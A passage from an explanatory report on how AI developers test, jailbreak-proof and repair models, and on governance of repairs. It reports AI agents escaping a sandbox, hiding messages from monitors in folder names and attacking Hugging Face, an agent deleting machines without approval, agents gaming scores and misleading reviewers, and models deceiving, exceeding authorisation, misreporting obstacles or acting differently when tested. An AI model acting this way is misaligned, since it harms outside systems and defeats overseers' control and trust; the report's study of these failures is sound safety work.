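*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported that an updated version added refusals in about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations (0.38 percent) and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

Limits on tools and permissions restrict what agents (models that act through other software) can do, whatever they try to do. During internal use at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without the user's approval. If its account had lacked permission to alter those machines, the command would have done no harm, whatever error led to it.

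A permission limit covers many untested cases, but it can't stop a model from writing dangerous instructions in a chat. It also blocks legitimate work that needs the missing permission. A milder option is to make the model ask before it takes a risky step. OpenAI can quickly change its rules for when the model should ask, but they work only if the model follows them, and a model that asks too often wastes the user's time.

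Developers can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the accounts involved. This limits how often an attacker can try. It may also catch a new kind of attack, because repeated probing looks suspicious even when no single message does. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would be a real obstacle. However, a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the user loses all access rather than one answer. A banned attacker may also open another account.

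Withholding a model from release protects it against every outside attack, including those nobody has thought of, but also prevents all legitimate outside use. Developers can instead withhold just some of a model's abilities. OpenAI, for example, reserves its most sensitive biological and cybersecurity functions for trusted users. Withholding a model doesn't prevent failures inside the company, such as the unauthorised clean-up of the virtual machines.

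A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can no longer rely on most of these repairs. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the classifiers, and the developer can't recall or patch that copy.

Developers usually combine several repairs. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The new safeguards also interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets users in ChatGPT and its coding tool retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

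### What a hundred attempts can do

A repair can greatly reduce an attack's success rate without stopping a persistent attacker. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 7 |
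| 1% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 693 |

Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. Someone who tries 100 times still has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If another repair cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, 1,000 attempts give the same chance, and attackers can often make that many. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a model that refused a request for a lethal mixture and then gave the recipe after thousands of automated attempts.

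Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a certain request once may refuse it every time, so 100 repetitions would achieve little more than one. But attackers also learn from failures and improve their later attempts. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why limiting attempts helps. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, banning an attacker after 20 attempts instead of 100 reduces the chance that any attempt succeeds from 63 percent to 18 percent.

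Defenders have an advantage when an attacker needs many jailbreaks to succeed in a row. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack took 50 exchanges, each needing its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak worked 90 percent of the time with no retries, the attacker would complete the attack about once in 200 tries. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same technique works in every exchange, so testers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

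### How long it takes to defeat the safeguards

The best public evidence that repairs have helped comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Even so, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

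Part of the increase arose because the expert could defeat the earlier system with a publicly known technique but had to invent a new one for the later system. Once someone publishes the new technique, the next attacker may need only minutes, unless the developer has already repaired the weakness. The comparison also covers only two systems.

Other subjects have weaker protection. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said typical times were five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). He also said that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise. Capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

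An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these experts. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes and versions of models without some guardrails, and let it switch off parts of the defence. But a company has to withstand many attackers, and one of them may get lucky or share a method with the rest.

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its own classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs by paying people to attack them. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The intervals below use the exact method for rare events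 and assume that every query is equally likely to reveal a vulnerability.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95 percent interval) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
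| Probe inside the model first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest rate, but the study is too small to show that it is safer than the oldest. If both had the same true rate, chance would produce a result this favourable to the final design about 15 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a gap that large between them and the oldest design less than 5 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the designs protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

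Anthropic compares the final design's 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent of its 2025 system. Most of that fall can't be due to the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073 percent when the researchers rebuilt it for this study. The clearest gain is that the final design needs only 3.5 percent of the older one's computing power, which makes it easier to keep running on every conversation.

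Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours of attacks. The paid attackers found none for the previous design either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When one group of attackers finds no universal jailbreak, the group's limits can therefore explain the result as much as the safeguard's strength.

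Tests of OpenAI's models have followed a similar course. The Decoder reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, according to a blog post by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and repaired the weaknesses behind them, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The GPT-5.6 repairs may have stopped the reported attacks without stopping close variants of them.

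### Repairs that AI agents designed

Jailbreaks involve a hostile user, but models also fail with ordinary users. They may agree with a false belief to please someone, which researchers call sycophancy, or state something that conflicts with what they otherwise treat as true. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak by training models further. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August.

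Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix ten types of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The teams worked on one type at a time, for up to 48 hours each. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the score before trying again.

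Each method was scored by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. Raising a model's result on a test from 60 to 80 percent, for example, would close half the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that brought no improvement on one test therefore had a combined score of zero, however well it did on the others.

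Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly held in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

When the agents tried to improve on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A repair aimed at a single test can miss related failures, just as a pamphlet about one airport test scenario may not help with another. The agents seem to have found broader repairs because they had to work on varied tests.

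The agents also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was unfair. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest one overstates the agents' performance.

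In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full safety training closed 72 percent. But Sonnet had used Petri scores to choose its repair, so Petri was not an independent test here, although it had been for the small models.

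The title of a blog version of the study claims that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's narrower title is more accurate, because the method only works on failures that people already know how to measure. If a failure is new or very rare, the agents have no score to improve.

The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. This matters because developers replace their models every few months. A given model doesn't get tired or rushed as a screener does, but its successor may behave differently. OpenAI found that seriously unwanted actions in coding work were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, though still rare. It suspects this is partly because the newer model is more persistent, a quality that also helps models finish difficult tasks. Training for a useful quality can therefore make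 an old failure more common even if no one changes the original repair.

### What passing a retest proves

A model can pass a retest because its training included the test. If a developer trains it on 500 failed prompts and then retests it on them, a perfect score may show only that it has learned those answers. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the test questions from the agents and keeping one test secret altogether. A monitoring program also checked each method's code for banned data before training began.

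Some agents still tried to cheat, and the researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and the researchers did not report any of the flagged methods as results.

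A human team could make the same mistake without meaning to. If an unrepaired model has a 5 percent chance of passing a retest by luck, it has about a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 retests. Easy retesting is an advantage only if the team reports every result.

Even an honest retest can miss rare failures. If a model passes all 3,000 of a set of independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a million similar requests would still produce 1,000 failures. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, but attackers deliberately look for requests the tests left out.

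The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results in the same way as a tip-off to airport screeners. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. If a model fails less often but recognises tests more often, its behaviour may have improved only during tests.

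More recent figures vary with the test. The UK AI Security Institute checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research unprompted, and saw signs in 3.2 percent of cases that the model was aware of being tested. The share was 9 percent when the model had to continue work in which sabotage had already begun. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16 percent of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5.

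The lower figure may mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned recognising them less often, because Apollo can count only the awareness that a model puts into words. Recognising a test also doesn't always help a model pass it. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples. But awareness can affect behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found a few cases in which a model noticed the test and acted differently.

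Developers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write the last reply, and counts the failures. When it checked this method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. Simulated coding work was also fairly convincing. When another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 percent. These tests estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but they are much less informative about a determined attacker.

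### Whether a lasting repair needs the internal cause

Some researchers want to find out what happens inside a model when it fails. In a retest, a model that has lost a harmful tendency can give the same answers as one that shows it only outside tests, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. If researchers knew which internal process caused the failure, they could check whether the repair had removed it. They might also be able to predict which untested requests would trigger it, instead of guessing from the failed examples.

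Developers may also wrongly believe that a repair has worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They are concerned with tasks whose results are hard to judge, rather than with jailbreak repairs, which a tester can try out. But a developer who relies on a flawed retest has the same problem, because a failed repair will look the same as a successful one.

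The opposing view is that broad retesting is enough. A model harms users through its behaviour, so testers should measure that, and an explanation of its internal workings may be wrong. Chen and colleagues' agents chose repairs by test scores, without having to establish the cause of each failure first, and the repairs still worked on new tests and larger models. Waiting for a full explanation would have left those failures in place.

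The need to look inside a model depends largely on whether tests can cover the failures that matter. They probably can for sycophancy, which is common, easy to provoke and already the subject of several good tests. The case for looking inside is stronger when a failure is very rare, or when the model might behave differently because it recognises a test, but current tools for doing so have achieved least in those cases. The UK AI Security Institute used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to detect deliberate underperformance. The probes worked well on small models but became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, as did programs that monitored only the model's words.

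Developers already use internal signals they can't fully explain. Anthropic's final classifier design starts with a probe, and OpenAI added similar detectors to GPT-5.6 Sol. To reduce sycophancy, Chen and colleagues' agents adjusted a model's internal activity so it would produce better examples for its own training. A probe can learn which patterns tend to accompany a dangerous answer without showing why the model gives one. If later training changes those patterns, the probe may miss the same failure in the next model, so developers have to retest the probe with each new version.

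## What AI developers have done with the failures they were shown

An AI developer can usually change a model quickly, so how long a known failure lasts depends mostly on whether somebody decides to act. OpenAI has described several of these decisions since April 2025. Some followed test results, and others followed incidents in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised that nobody was testing for. Like red-team findings, these incidents reveal weaknesses the developer needs to fix.

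Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models and has good reason to present its decisions favourably, so its accounts are most convincing where it admits mistakes.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

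OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, before it launched the update, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk of it in this model for some time. The formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

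The testers' doubts reached people who could have stopped the launch, but those people overruled them. The decision may have looked reasonable at the time, because the testers had only a vague impression and several sets of numbers supported the launch. But one of those sets came from a trial that measured whether users liked the model, which was a poor way to detect sycophancy. OpenAI believes the update became more sycophantic partly because its training rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A sycophantic model can score well in such a trial for the same reason.

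OpenAI's rules also made it easy to go ahead with the launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used results on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when other test results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions.

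The rollback removed the faulty update within days, but sycophancy persisted. It was still among the failures that Chen and colleagues set their AI agents to repair in August 2026. Nobody could judge OpenAI's promise to block launches until the company had both a finished product and a bad test result.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. The break-in was an incident rather than a test result, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skill, not whether they would escape.

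OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates of the earlier warnings. Most of these warnings involved Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | No response described |
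| 27 June | A security alert led back to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, then rebuilt it without the weaknesses the agents had used |
| 19 to 20 July | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and probably Hugging Face's | Stopped the test and started to remove the agents' access |

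The alert on 27 June reached people who could have raised the alarm, but they misjudged it. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had connected it with the test a week earlier. The FAA's red team findings had similarly failed to get from one office to another.

The repair of 5 and 6 July was too narrow. OpenAI removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the requests agents could make to it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The agents also made a new message board that day by hiding their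 messages in folder names instead of files.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The second escape used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, so OpenAI had no patch to apply. But OpenAI had just learned that its agents would look for such flaws, and it could have kept the hacking tests switched off until the environment no longer depended on one service. OpenAI itself concluded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

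Its investigation also found a cause that had little to do with Artifactory. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, a research prototype, to be highly persistent, and when it could not solve a task it often looked for the answer elsewhere. During training, the prototype had sometimes earned rewards for getting around its limits, which reinforced the habit, and blocking one route to the internet could not remove it. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

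OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. It asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This let them study the attack in detail but excluded the weeks in which staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue. OpenAI said it was reviewing its own handling of those weeks separately.

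### The pause and the next escape

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

The break-in was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI responds to an incident than the timing suggests.

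The August repairs were much broader than those of early July. OpenAI put stronger barriers around any code its models write, and began to monitor the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test kept running because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

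OpenAI calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied closely.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Another agent escaped on 20 September. It was in training and meant to work offline, but it exploited a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Nothing in these accounts links the escape to the run restarted in August.

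The same kind of failure had recurred within two months of the July response, but OpenAI noticed it far sooner. In July, 12 days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the first attempt to contain them. In September the gap was a matter of hours, and the public accounts describe much less damage. OpenAI's repair to detection seems to have worked better than its repair to containment. Still, two and a half hours is far longer than the 30-minute rule allows, if that alert was serious enough for the rule to apply.

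OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again and red-teamed the strengthened environment by setting teams of AI agents to break out of it. The agents discovered unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that it patched the software, tightened the network and improved its monitors before it resumed training on 1 October. In July, it had restarted the tests before discovering the remaining weakness.

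OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Ordinary users therefore went without the fix for months.

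OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It has been searching its models' past activity since July, so that number mostly reflects the extent of the search and isn't evidence that escapes have become more common.

### Two retests of the same model

OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a test for later models. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and, as bait, surrounded them with security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the July break-in, attacked these systems in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, never attacked them.

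The repair looks successful, but the figures should be read with caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that advertises the model, describes a test informed by the same incident and gives a different figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 48 percent, without explaining the difference. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, the revision clarified how the bait test related to the model's training and added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

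An outside test gave the opposite result. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain, which means tampering with software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, although the institute ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that the model sometimes carried on after being told that anything not listed was off limits. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it.

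The institute switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards for these tests and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A customer would be much less likely to see such an attack. Still, the two results are compatible, because Astra had stopped attacking the kind of target used in OpenAI's retest but attacked another kind more often than its predecessor did.

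### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of a developer acting on what its testers found. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. Its internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the work users had authorised without asking them first, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

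Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. It had improved at persisting when a task became hard, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The same trade-off had gone wrong with the research prototype in the summer.

In April 2025, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' doubts. This time, formal tests found the kind of behaviour that the company had promised to treat as a reason to block a launch, and it blocked one without customers having to discover the problem first. It also gave up a new product just before its annual developer conference, when doing so was commercially awkward.

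OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for the decision. It had paused training after an escape only days before, and regulators and reporters were watching it closely. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually embarrassing that week. The cost was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The decision shows that OpenAI can act on a test result, but one case under so much pressure is not enough to tell how often it does.

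Shelving a model also doesn't repair it. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its safety report describes a problem similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol leave out obstacles more often when describing their work. OpenAI said it was still investigating why.

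In early tests, the new models were more easily persuaded to break their rules than GPT-6 Astra was, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 before it knew why the model left obstacles out of its reports, seven weeks after it had treated a similar failure as a reason to hold back GPT-6.1. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. The published comparison doesn't include GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may be the more honest of the two, and leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than lying about an action. To its credit, OpenAI published the result, while TSA does not publish its own.

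### What happens to reports from outsiders

Researchers outside the companies also find failures, but they have less influence over what happens next. METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products. The groups said in October that they had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported.

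The public record of this case is more complete than for most outside findings, because it includes a named finder, a named recipient and a claimed repair. It doesn't include an independent retest or an account of what happened to any weakness that did not affect released products.

Outside researchers whom no company has invited to test its models may not know where to report a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued that general-purpose AI lacked the reporting system that software security had built up over decades. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also proposed that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and that a central body pass each report to every company it concerns. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models,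 and a private report to the first company leaves the others exposed.

Their proposals cover the first two steps, the report and its recipient. A company that receives a perfect report can still leave the flaw unfixed, unless it has promised to fix it by a deadline or the finder can publish it, as Project Zero does.

Feffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether AI red-teaming was a real safeguard or "security theater", a show of protection. They compared exercises across the industry and found little agreement on what testers should look for or what should follow from the results. They criticized companies and governments for presenting a loosely defined activity as an answer to almost any risk, but did not call all red-teaming useless.

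That criticism is now partly out of date as a description of the testing itself. OpenAI's exercise in September 2026 had a specific purpose, found ways out of the sandbox and led to patches before training resumed. The criticism of what happens after a test holds up better, because companies still decide for themselves which findings to fix and what to publish about them.

### No public repair rate

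To compare AI developers with TSA or software makers, one would want to know how many findings each company received in a year, how many it fixed, how long the fixes took and how many passed an independent retest. OpenAI's accounts of these cases don't include those figures. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it had patched the "vast majority" of the tricks it had seen models use to earn rewards without doing the task as intended, but it did not say how many tricks there were or how it checked the patches.

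Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that its safeguards still covered every jailbreak found in earlier rounds of testing, and it set up a team to respond to new ones around the clock. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how well one layer of defence resists a chosen set of attacks, not what share of reported jailbreaks OpenAI has fixed. OpenAI published them in an announcement of a product it was about to sell.

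The closest figures to a repair rate come from companies that sell security tests. One of them, Cobalt, reported in 2025 that organisations had resolved 21 percent of the flaws its testers found in applications built on generative AI, compared with 48 percent of flaws of all kinds. Cobalt benefits if its customers worry about unrepaired flaws, and those customers are not a random sample. The figure also covers businesses that build products on top of a model, many of which can't change the model itself. It suggests that these businesses struggle to repair flaws, but it is weak evidence of how often OpenAI or Anthropic repair theirs.

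### Who can compel a repair

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders, assesses whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this work. The people who decide whether to delay a product are therefore mostly those who would profit from selling it, although they do sometimes delay one, as in the GPT-6.1 decision.

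Several external arrangements now cover the testing of advanced models. Most require more testing or reporting, but few require developers to fix the failures found.

| Arrangement | Testing and reporting | Repair | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | Risk reports and safety roadmaps | Up to the company | Mainly Anthropic |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Evaluators work inside the company | No power to order one | The company that invites them |
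| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty | Nobody, in law |
| California's law on frontier AI | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | Only what the developer's own framework promises | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Tests for the most powerful models and reports of serious incidents | Yes, for risks on a large scale | The European Commission |

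Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which was close to a duty to repair. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a company can use that argument whenever a rival is close, which is also when it would lose the most by pausing.

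In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could address one of the gaps in the Hugging Face case, because if they had already been inside the company, they might have seen the warnings in May and June. It is less clear what they could have done about them. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research gave the two groups enough access to find weaknesses, but they still had to take OpenAI's word that it had repaired them.

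Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, and President Trump called it morally binding. An outside auditor may well discover that a company has left a finding open for a year, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make the company act, so the auditor would be in much the same position as the DHS inspector general.

California's law, in force since January 2026, works less directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and it lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow that framework. If a developer's framework promises to repair a certain kind of weakness before release, that promise therefore has some legal force. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for breaking a commitment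 they have removed.

The EU has the clearest power to make developers fix failures. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks they find, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, these powers resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority over power plants, but the European Commission has had only a few months to use them.

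The AI Act may also be hard to apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because it generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was commercially available, so the commission would have a firmer basis for demanding that OpenAI fix that model.
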